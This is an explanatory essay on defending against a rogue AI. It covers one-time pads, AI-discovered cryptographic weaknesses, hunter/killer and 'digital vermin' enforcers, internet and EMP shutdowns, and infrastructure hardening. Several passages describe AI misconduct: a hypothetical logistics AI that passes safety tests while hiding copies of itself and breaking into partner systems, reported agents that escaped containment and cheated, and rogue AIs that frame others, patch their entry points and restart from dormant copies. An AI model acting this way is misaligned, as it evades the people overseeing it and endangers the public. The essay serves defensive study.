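A security proof holds against an attacker of any intelligence, as long as its assumptions are true, because even the smartest attacker can't find an input that doesn't exist. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 report for the research organization RAND, look for other defenses with this property. They hypothesize that even a superintelligence has to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits, though they don't promise perfect protection. They want to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any attacker, by stating exactly what it can do and then designing against that.

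They illustrate this with a story in which Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. AIvan can discover stored keys at the start, and by the end it may be inventing new physics. In response, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, put up Faraday shielding (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), and adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they resort to a one-time pad.

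A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender uses once and then destroys. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. To send HOLD with the key QXMB, Alice adds the letters in pairs, starting again from A whenever she passes Z, and gets XLXE. Bob has the same key and subtracts it. AIvan sees only XLXE. It could try all 456,976 four-letter keys, and one of them would give HOLD. But the key SDGA would give FIRE, and some other key would give every other four-letter message. Since Alice chose the key at random, all of them are equally likely. In symbols,

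P(*message* | *ciphertext*) = P(*message*)

so AIvan knows no more about the content after seeing the ciphertext than it did before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the proof in the 1940s. More computing power is no help, because the information AIvan wants isn't in what it intercepted.

The pad is secure only if it is never reused. Soviet officials reused some of theirs in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read part of the traffic. Alice and Bob also have to exchange a pad in advance, which is practical for two command posts but not for a shop with a million customers. The pad hides the contents of a message, but not the fact that Alice sent it. It also doesn't stop tampering on its own, although other methods that use up secret keys can make a forgery as unlikely as the users want.

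Information theory therefore guarantees that AIvan can't read the message without the pad, so the pad has to be physically protected. An AI with no physical presence can't open a safe, and a signal can't pass through a good enough metal enclosure. These limits hold however clever AIvan is, but the enclosure may have a gap, or AIvan may get control of a robot or hire a burglar. New physics might also overturn an assumption about what shielding can block, which is presumably why the story ends with the pad.

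### Encryption that rests on difficulty

Almost all the encryption people use is weaker, because it relies on a short key and a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The intercepted message contains the information an attacker needs, and the only obstacle is the work of extracting it.

Physics rules out breaking a 256-bit key by brute force on a conventional computer. Just counting through all the possible values, even on a computer cooled to the temperature of outer space, would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in more than 100 billion billion years. But a mathematical shortcut would avoid the counting, and for most ciphers nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. The evidence against one is that many clever people have looked and failed, which is much less reassuring if the attacker is cleverer than all of them.

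In July 2026 an AI found a shortcut that experts had missed for attacking HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, Claude Mythos Preview cut HAWK's key strength in half in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits divides that work by about 18 billion billion.

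The attack used a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's lattice, the regular grid of points the scheme is built on. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on one server. *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that HAWK's developers withdrew it from the competition. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't extend to the other candidates or to lattice encryption in general.

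The same research sped up an attack on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack doesn't affect AES as people use it, because it works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and even then it needs an impractical amount of specially chosen data.

The second shock, in October, was more theoretical. The 3-SAT problem is to find out whether any setting of *n* on/off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that, under the hypothesis, the worst case takes exponential time, and better methods might lower the rate of growth but never below some fixed exponential rate.

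OpenAI announced an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. The notation 2^*o*(*n*) means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Researchers had routinely assumed the hypothesis to show that other problems are hard, and all of those results have now lost that support.

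OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) did not break any deployed encryption. Everyday ciphers don't depend on the hypothesis, and the new method offers no practical advantage at any realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of the algorithm just tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A cipher can also remain secure when a shortcut exists. Mathematicians have long known ways to factor large numbers in less than exponential time, and engineers kept the RSA cipher safe from ordinary computers by making its keys longer.

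A result from November 30 bears more directly on encryption in use. Anthropic's unreleased models found a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers reviewed the algorithm and found no practical threat. At the sizes people use, the new attack needs far more computation than the best older ones, which are already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations wouldn't be nearly enough to break the smallest versions.

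The reviewers expect someone to improve the attack but don't know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic is now less confident that structured lattices, which both standards use, will stay secure over time. Other results it released the same day made it more confident in unstructured lattices. Anthropic and the reviewers want organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources.

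These findings suggest that Alice and Bob were right to do more than adopt post-quantum algorithms. As with gaps in DNA screening, a rogue AI that found a practical weakness would keep quiet about it, so the encryption could fail without anyone noticing. The AI could also decrypt old messages it had recorded. One precaution is to combine two ciphers based on unrelated problems, so that the attacker has to break both. Major browsers already do this by pairing ML-KEM with an older method.

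### Air gaps and people

Critics of the RAND proposal object that many of its safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet got into an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive, even though the plant had an air gap, meaning no connection to other networks. A Faraday cage doesn't stop a person from carrying a secret outside, and the strongest cipher is useless if the AI talks someone into handing over the key. Critics also doubt there would be enough time, since organizations would need years to install and repeatedly re-evaluate such protections, and AI might advance much faster. Finally, defenders would have an enormous amount to protect, from weapons stockpiles to self-driving cars.

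Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that manipulating people is never certain to work and that an AI risks discovery by trying. Organizations can increase that risk by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a key among them. Secret sharing can divide a key into five pieces so that all five together rebuild it and any four reveal nothing about it. This guarantee comes from information theory, like the one-time pad's, so the AI has to persuade all five people who hold the pieces.

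Requiring five people's consent to release a key protects it less well against a more persuasive AI. Suppose the AI approaches all five, and half of those who refuse report it. If it has a 50% chance of persuading each person, it gets the key only 3% of the time, and someone reports it 76% of the time. If it has a 90% chance, it gets the key 59% of the time, and someone reports it only 23% of the time. Adding more people would help, but only if they decide independently. A forged order from their common boss or a convincing fake emergency could fool all of them at once.

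RAND answers the other objections more modestly, arguing that each layer makes the attacker use time, computing power or energy and gives people more chances to notice it and adapt. This argument is reasonable against an AI that is only somewhat ahead, and it gives organizations a reason to begin early with the few systems that matter most. It doesn't solve the problem of hardening everything in time. An alarm also has to reach a responder who can act on it, and that responder may have to be another AI if the attacker works at machine speed.

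## What an AI enforcer would have to do

An AI enforcer would have to notice that an AI is doing something wrong, identify which AI it is, reach the computers it runs on, disable every copy, and keep it from coming back. If the enforcer fails at any of these tasks, the rogue AI will still be running somewhere or soon will be again.

If it succeeds, the attacks stop, which no barrier can achieve. A barrier that blocks 99% of attacks leaves the attacker free to try again, and after 100 independent attempts there is a 63% chance that at least one has worked. Now suppose an enforcer also goes after the attacker following each failed attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the enforcer removes the attacker after a failure with probability *c*, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

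*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*)

With *s* at 1% and *c* at 20%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 5%, however long it would have kept trying. A badly outmatched enforcer provides much less protection. If *c* falls to 1%, the attacker eventually succeeds half the time.

An enforcer can also adapt to new kinds of attack. An air filter does nothing about poisoned water, so someone has to design and install a separate barrier for that. But an enforcer that has tracked down the AI behind a plague can also stop its next attack, even one of a kind nobody has seen before.

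### Noticing the violation

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025), an analysis for the Existential Risk Observatory, describes a hypothetical logistics AI, LogiCore-7, that has passed its safety tests but is secretly trying to keep control of its network. It hides copies of itself in neighboring systems and calls them protection against faults. It also breaks into the control systems of partner warehouses and calls that efficiency work. Its developers' checks find nothing, but separate monitoring systems detect a rise in encrypted traffic between computers that have no obvious reason to be connected. They also detect that the AI is using far more computing power to copy itself than logistics requires. Staff then isolate its servers.

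In the story, outsiders can see the network and know what LogiCore-7 is supposed to be doing. Without that, they would find it much harder to notice a rogue AI, because huge numbers of legitimate AI agents also copy files, rent servers and open network connections all day.

Real agents have already tried to hide. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post by Yoshua Bengio, describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to evade detection, and coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. It is hard to tell from these known cases how many others people missed.

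False alarms are also a problem. Suppose an enforcer watches ten million agents, of which 100 are rogue. If it catches 99% of the rogue agents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others, it will flag 99 rogue agents and about 10,000 innocent ones. Shutting them all down might be acceptable in an emergency, but not every day. The enforcer therefore has to investigate, which gives the rogue agents time to act.

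### Identifying the culprit

An AI attacker may be harder to identify than a soldier in uniform or a human criminal with a face and a history. An AI model may be running for thousands of customers at once, so an investigator who recognizes the model may still not know which copy carried out an attack, or whether a person told it to.

RAND tested how this uncertainty would affect a government in a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). It ran the exercise four times in 2025 with different groups, 50 people in all. The players included current and former US officials as well as analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

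In the first half, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the country, and there are reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

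The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response and for moves to preempt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess could do a lot of damage, and a rogue AI that understood this would have a good reason to frame someone else for the attack.

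The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested steps that were largely forms of hardening: strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

In every run, the players wanted to counterattack once they knew an AI was responsible, but they were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted the government to be able to analyze an unfamiliar AI quickly, and many noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to organize a response.

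The exercise is good evidence that experienced people would disagree about what to do until they knew the culprit. RAND scripted the exercise so that participants learned the answer after a week, so it doesn't show how long finding out would really take.

### Reaching and disabling every copy

An AI is a set of files that can run in many places at once, whereas a person has one body and a state has a territory that is hard to move. An enforcer may have to disable every copy of a rogue AI, because one surviving copy may be able to replace all the others. If it disables each copy with probability *p*, independently of the rest, its chance of disabling all *n* is *p*^*n*. With 1,000 copies, an enforcer that is 99% reliable on each copy will almost certainly miss some. At 99.9% it disables them all 37% of the time, and at 99.99% about 90% of the time.

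The enforcer can keep hunting for copies it missed, but the AI can also keep copying itself. If the number of copies doubles every day, the enforcer has to remove more than half of them daily to reduce the total. Starting from 10,000 copies, removing 40% a day leaves about 62,000 after ten days, while removing 60% leaves about 1,100. A large model needs expensive chips to run, so the doubling can't last long and active copies have a limited number of places to hide, but a dormant copy needs only disk space.

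In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), who also worked on the exercise, asks what the United States could do worldwide, alone and at short notice, against an AI that has already spread and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers specialized AI tools, shutting down the internet, and electromagnetic pulse.

One of the tools is "digital vermin", an idea he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto the machines the rogue AI is using and waste computing power on useless calculations. They would keep modifying themselves to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. Depriving the rogue AI of computing power would be enough, without deleting it, but a sufficiently capable AI might still wipe out the vermin. People would also want a kill switch to remove the vermin afterward, and the rogue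 AI might find the switch and use it first.

The other tool, "hunter/killer AI", comes closest to a full enforcer. It would break into the same machines, find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer says it must be good at hacking, strong enough to beat an adaptable opponent, and still under human control or aligned with people. He suspects that the last two requirements may be incompatible, because restraints that keep the hunter safe could also make it lose to an AI without them. But the hunter could have more computing power, since its owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered machines it had broken into.

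Getting into those machines could be harder than it sounds. In arguing for the vermin, Vermeer assumes that the rogue AI hasn't secured the machines, but an AI that took over a server through a software flaw could then patch that flaw. The enforcer would then have to attack a hardened target. Patching becomes more useful to a rogue AI that is already inside as the world gets better at securing software.

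### Shutting down the internet or the electronics

If enforcers can't get to the copies, people could try to cut the copies off from one another. Vermeer considers three ways of shutting down the internet:

- **Routing.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the biggest carriers all withdrew this information at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those carriers are probably outside the United States, and a clever AI might set up routes of its own.
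- **Names.** The domain name system translates names into numeric addresses. Twelve organizations run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States, so this may be the easier target. However, other computers store copies of the records, and most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numeric addresses directly.
- **Cables.** Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points, where networks connect, along with key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private lines would still carry some.

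None of these would delete a single copy of the AI, and all of them would harm everyone who depends on the internet. People would still have to find and delete the copies, without the internet to help them coordinate. An AI enforcer that travels over the network could no longer reach the copies. Vermeer suggests combining the methods, such as by sending in the AI tools first and shutting down the internet afterward, but the tools would then have only as long as people were willing to leave the network running.

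The last resort is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics over a wide area. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much damage this would do to the machines the AI depends on. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse's field strength to a tenth, and data centers may be as well shielded. The pulses could cripple the power grid people need while the AI recovers from backups or carries on with shielded robots. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

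Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. He thinks the AI tools have a somewhat better chance than the others, though still a highly speculative one. Anthropic's Mythos model has since made the hacking skill these tools need less speculative, but a rogue AI could have the same skill, so this does little to settle who would win.

His conclusion applies to an AI that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data center, which he says would probably be better when people know where the targets are. An enforcer would therefore have a much easier job if it caught a rogue AI in three known buildings than if it found the AI a month later on machines in eighty countries.

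### Keeping it disabled

Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software, shows how hard it is to make a shutdown last. In January 2021, police from several countries took over its servers, and in April an update they had sent out removed it from victims' machines. Although the police had noticed Emotet, identified it, reached it and disabled it on a huge number of computers, it was spreading again by November, about ten months after the takeover.

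A rogue AI would have more ways to return than a person, whom a prison can hold for decades. It could leave copies in storage with instructions to start later. Someone who had stolen the model could run it again, or its developer might train a new one with the same fault. The enforcer can't contain every copy if it doesn't know who has them, so it would have to keep searching indefinitely, and people would have to live with the surveillance that requires.

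### The rules an enforcer would have to follow

A rogue AI can hack any server it finds, spend stolen money and trick people into helping it. An enforcer that answers to people can't, because its owners are liable for what it does. Otto and SammyDMartin consider this a major disadvantage for the enforcer. They describe five legal forms a defensive AI could take, modeled on the organizations that protect people from one another.

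| Legal form | What it may do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | Has few legal options outside its clients' servers |
| Police | Use wider powers against an AI that breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime and stay within its own state's territory |
| Army | Act abroad without following an adversary's laws | Has to obey the law of war, usually can't act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
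| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Could cause an escalation if someone discovers it |
| Sovereign | Do anything the constitution allows, because it runs the state or closely advises its leader | Needs the backing of political leaders or its own democratic mandate |

Suppose a rogue AI is running partly on rented servers in Germany and partly on hacked home computers in a country that refuses to cooperate. A German police AI could get the rented servers shut down without hacking, because the company that owns them would obey a legal order. It couldn't shut down the home computers. An army or a security service might be able to, but the other country could reasonably see that as an attack.

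The owner's consent matters too. A company whose AI has escaped will probably welcome help, but some owners may not believe their AI is dangerous, and a few may want it to take over. Otto and SammyDMartin think that in those cases perhaps only an official police AI could intervene, and only after the rogue AI had broken a law. An AI that gained power through persuasion and legal purchases might never give the police a reason to act.

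Obeying the law also has advantages, because a lawful enforcer can have money, staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. These help most with noticing and identifying the attacker, because the companies that run the networks hold the evidence. The players in RAND's exercise expected the government to depend on those companies for information about the AI's behavior. The law is more of an obstacle when the enforcer has to enter a stranger's computer in another country, which is most of the work of stopping an AI that has spread worldwide.

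Otto and SammyDMartin don't claim to know which side would win. Governments could give defensive AIs more freedom, but those new powers could themselves threaten people, and voters may not accept them until after a disaster. A more modest step would be to decide in advance who may authorize which actions. RAND's players wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent and a back channel to China.

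### Would friendly AIs be enough?

Even an enforcer with good legal powers and plenty of computers might lose. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-behaved AIs could fail to protect the world in many scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual work as people can.) Attacking may be easier than defending, the well-behaved AIs may lack resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act.

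A government might not be able to tell whether to trust an AI enforcer. For example, a friendly AI might warn that a rogue AI will strike tomorrow and ask for permission to seize ten thousand foreign servers tonight. The government couldn't check the AI's reasoning in time, and it would know that a manipulative AI might make the same request. A cautious government would refuse, and might be right to.

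Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The other options he considers are drastic. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could rely on friendly AIs that don't let people correct them or shut them down, which would remove the delay but also the safeguard. Or they could build an enormous defense system after a catastrophe convinced everyone it was needed. He isn't optimistic that any of these will happen. Vermeer reached a similar dilemma from the technical side three years later, when he worried that a hunter/killer AI might not be both controllable and strong enough.

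Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, supposes that AIs do follow orders. As more people acquire AIs that can improve themselves, he thinks, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding while their AI rapidly gets smarter and better at attacking. Hiding is harder if rapid improvement takes a large data center, because inspectors can look for the building and its power supply. Herd's argument is much stronger if it takes only a few racks of chips. In a comment on Otto and SammyDMartin's post, he calls defenses like the ones they propose a stopgap that might make people safer for months to years. That could be well worth having if people used the time to find something better.

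Bengio has argued for building defensive AIs anyway. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several countries that would work together on defending people against rogue AIs. He presents this as a "plan B" in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. Spreading the work over many laboratories is meant to avoid a single point of failure and to keep any one company or government from gaining too much power. He also wants strong democratic oversight of the network. The proposal partly answers the worry about a single all-powerful enforcer, although the laboratories would have to coordinate quickly in a crisis, and their AIs would have to refuse to collude with the attacker.

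Yoshua Bengio's current project is narrower. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that he launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. It has since received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LawZero is building an AI that has no goals of its own in the world and can serve as a guardrail for other systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes LawZero's published formal safety case for using such an AI to watch, judge and block the models an organization already runs.

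A guardrail of this kind avoids most of the difficulties of hunting. It monitors a known AI with the owner's permission, and it can block an action before any copies escape. It also doesn't need the independence that makes a hunter/killer AI dangerous. But it protects people only from AIs whose operators have installed it, and a rogue AI running on stolen servers would have no guardrail.

Bengio wants international governance as well as defensive AIs. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists rogue AI, destruction by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones as dangers, and wants countries to manage advanced AI together. In September 2026 he said that humanity was losing control of AI and called for treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards, with limits like those on nuclear weapons. Treaties could require guardrails on AIs whose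 owners wouldn't install them voluntarily, but someone would still have to find the AIs that didn't comply.

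## Keeping power, water and food running under attack and shutdown

Shutting down the internet or the power grid to stop a rogue AI would also cut off the people the shutdown was meant to protect. The AI might cause the same outage itself, to kill people or make them give in. Hardening physical systems helps in both cases, because a town that can pump water without the internet keeps its water supply whoever caused the outage.

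### Running without a network

Small industrial computers called controllers run most of the pumps, valves and circuit breakers in a modern utility. An attacker who reaches one over the internet may be able to stop or misuse the equipment it runs. From late July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states reported attacks of this kind, according to an official notice described in Flare's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*. The notice named two series of controllers from one manufacturer. Shared equipment creates a risk of common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event defeats several barriers at once.

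The simplest protection is being able to operate equipment by hand, as Ukrainian crews did to restore power after a cyberattack in 2015. This works only if the equipment still has manual controls and enough people know how to use them.

Separating networks makes it harder for an attacker to get in. *CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025) asks operators of critical services to be able to cut their vital control systems off from every other network for three months while still supplying people, and to rebuild those systems completely from offline backups. A follow-up guide (Australian Signals Directorate and foreign partners, 2026) describes how a fictional electricity company could isolate itself in steps. The company stops staff from logging in remotely, then cuts the links between its office computers and its control systems, then drops less important links to other utilities,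 and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The agencies recommend testing this on all vital systems together, because a control room may turn out to depend on an office server for something as basic as the time of day.

Isolation has its own risks. Isolated systems miss security patches, and staff have to carry data in on USB drives, which is probably how Stuxnet crossed an air gap. Isolation can also come too late, because malicious code already inside can act after the connection is cut. Some utilities can't isolate every site because their equipment is spread over a region and has to communicate over someone else's lines. The Directorate advises them to encrypt the traffic and treat the telephone company's network as hostile.

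Most of this is still at the planning stage. The Directorate expects that operators may struggle at first to isolate their systems completely. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued similar advice in May 2026, with the goal that operators could run in isolation for weeks to months. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency had begun only its first couple of pilot assessments, and that layoffs, retirements and forced relocations had depleted the regional offices that were supposed to help. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages water utilities to keep a printed copy of their isolation plans, an inexpensive step they could take immediately.

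### Spare parts, fuel and food

Operators cannot run equipment by hand if it has been destroyed, and software can destroy it. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that reconnected it to the grid while it was out of sync.

Large power transformers, which change the voltage between power stations and customers, would be especially hard to replace. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that manufacturers make only about 1.3 of each design, so a spare from one site often won't fit another. The largest weigh about 400 tons, and many stand in isolated, unprotected places. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the wait for a new transformer has grown from about six months to more than two years. *Securing Canada's Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (Electrifying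 Canada, 2026) puts the wait for large ones at up to four years.

The shortage may get worse. Tuddenham describes a Johns Hopkins University study projecting that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years if demand for electricity stays high, and about 25% short if trade is disrupted as well. If demand grows only modestly, there would be enough. Data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the shortfall in grid equipment, so the AI industry is competing for equipment that might be needed as spares after an attack by a rogue AI. In *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid*, the Institute for Security and Technology proposes a modest federal stockpile of standardized transformers. Standard designs would let one spare replace many different units, but stockpiling during a shortage would leave utilities with fewer transformers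 to install.

Local generation makes people less dependent on large transformers. A clinic with solar panels and a battery can keep its refrigerators running during a blackout. But many rooftop solar systems switch off when the grid fails, to protect line workers, unless the owner has installed equipment that lets them run without the grid. Hospitals usually rely on diesel generators for backup power, with only enough fuel for days.

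*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, argues that food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but that no state has acted on their findings. Stocks for more ordinary emergencies do exist. Switzerland, for example, requires companies to hold several months' supply of staple foods, fuels and some medicines. But insulin lasts only about a month without refrigeration, so people who depend on it need electricity as well as a stockpile.

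### Permission built into hardware

For robots and weapons, the problem is how to stop them. Gruetzemacher suggests letting autonomous robots work only if equipment under human control regularly renews their permission, and putting the check in hardware or firmware, where ordinary software can't override it. For instance, a chip might let power reach a robot's motors only if the robot had received a digitally signed permit within the past day. People would keep the signing key offline, so a rogue AI that took over the robot's software couldn't forge a permit, and the robot would stop when its last one expired.

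With daily permits, a robot that the AI hijacks just after a renewal could keep going for almost 24 hours. Hourly permits would reduce this to less than an hour, but an hour-long fault in the permit system would then stop every ambulance and harvester that used it. The AI might cause such a fault on purpose. It might also build robots without the chip.

Nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard. In the 1960s the United States began fitting them with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. Gruetzemacher offers the idea for robots as an example that experts would still have to work out in much more detail.

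### Infrastructure as a weapon

Critics of hardening point out that an attacker can turn infrastructure against people as well as break it. A water system can spread poison, and a hacked car can run people over. Keeping the service running doesn't help against such attacks, because they depend on it running. The Australian Signals Directorate's history of attacks on industrial systems includes Triton, malware that targeted safety systems at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017.

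Physical limits are a better defense against this. If a waterworks' chlorine pump is too small to deliver a harmful dose, no command can make it deliver one. A mechanical valve can release the pressure in a tank before it bursts, whatever the software reports. But engineers would have to find each of these dangers and redesign the equipment, which is harder than disconnecting a cable.

Another problem, which critics of the RAND proposal also raised, is the number of targets. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. There are far more connected industrial systems. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly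 134,000 industrial control systems worldwide that are exposed to the internet. Another security company, Bitsight, detected about 170,000 a month on average in 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Bitsight* (2026). These counts depend heavily on method. Flare compares four counts of exposed controllers made by the company named in the water attacks, and the highest is about two and a half times the lowest.

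Nuclear warheads and industrial equipment such as pumps are difficult to protect for different reasons. Nine governments control the warheads and already guard them, but one failure could kill millions of people. The person who should fix a piece of industrial equipment can be hard even to find. Roughly 94,000 of the systems Censys found, about 70%, are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration data often list the telephone company instead of the owner.

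Critics are right that nobody can protect everything, but defenders can start with the attacks that would be enough on their own for the attacker to win, which might include taking control of a nuclear arsenal. Losing one village water pump wouldn't decide the outcome, but thousands of pumps failing on the same day would be much more serious, so defenders can't ignore small targets that share the same weakness.

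### From impossible to extremely costly

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, also helps people decide what to harden. Following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and people can only make such a case less likely by building resilience beforehand. If it is extremely costly, people can still contain the AI by denying it the data centers, networks, robots, factories or power it needs, and then remove it before lifting the restrictions.

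The response depends on how the AI got out of control. For accidents, such as many AI agents competing for electricity faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading during a crash. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting, he wants people to escalate in stages. They might first isolate a single data center, then shut down networks and computing more widely, and as a last resort cut off power and production. He expects this final step to disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

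Gruetzemacher claims that hardening can let people regain control from a rogue AI where that would otherwise be impossible, though doing so would still cause extreme harm. Suppose a country's power stations can be turned off only through software that the AI has taken over. People can't cut the power to its data centers, so they may have no way to stop it. But if every station has a shutdown switch that works only by hand, and restarting requires two people to be physically present, they can still black out the data centers, though the blackout would do terrible damage. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition, such as having these switches, that must hold for people to regain control. Engineers would then secure each one using the kind of physical and mathematical limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for, which no AI can get around.

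The switches show how easily such a list could miss something. Some large data centers have their own gas turbines, so blacking out the public grid wouldn't stop them. An AI that wanted a blackout might also trick the staff into using the switches. Gruetzemacher admits that his examples have limitations and that the list would probably need constant work, and he doesn't know which organization could manage it. His claim is plausible for any particular weakness that people find and fix, but it is much harder to know whether they have found enough to recover control from an AI that is better at finding weaknesses than they are.

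### Affording a shutdown

Few leaders would want to order a blackout that might kill millions of their own people. Gruetzemacher therefore calls for another kind of resilience, the ability to live through the measures used to contain an AI. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when it is needed if they know that people will still have food, water and medicine.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *q* be the probability that a suspected AI takeover is real, *L* the number of people it would kill, *H* the number the shutdown would kill, and *e* the chance that the shutdown would stop the takeover. Ordering the shutdown saves lives on average if

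*q* > *H* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose the takeover would kill a billion people and the shutdown has a 50% chance of stopping it. If the shutdown would kill 100 million people in an unprepared world, leaders should be more than 20% sure that the threat is real before ordering it. Stockpiles and manual controls that reduced those deaths to 10 million would lower that threshold to 2%. This calculation counts only deaths, so leaders who also want people to keep control of their future would act on even weaker evidence.

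The lower threshold is useful because good evidence may arrive too late. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before anyone cuts off power and production, but concedes that people may not reach it quickly. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. It also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

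A shutdown might also have to last a long time, because dormant copies of the AI could outlast a short one. Gruetzemacher imagines a program that follows the news and, once people seem to be relaxing the restrictions, restarts the AI from files hidden on ordinary people's devices. A country with three months of supplies would have time to search for such copies, while one with a week's supplies would probably have to reconnect before it could do so. The Australian target would also help, because utilities that can run for three months without outside networks could keep working through the kind of internet shutdown Vermeer considered.

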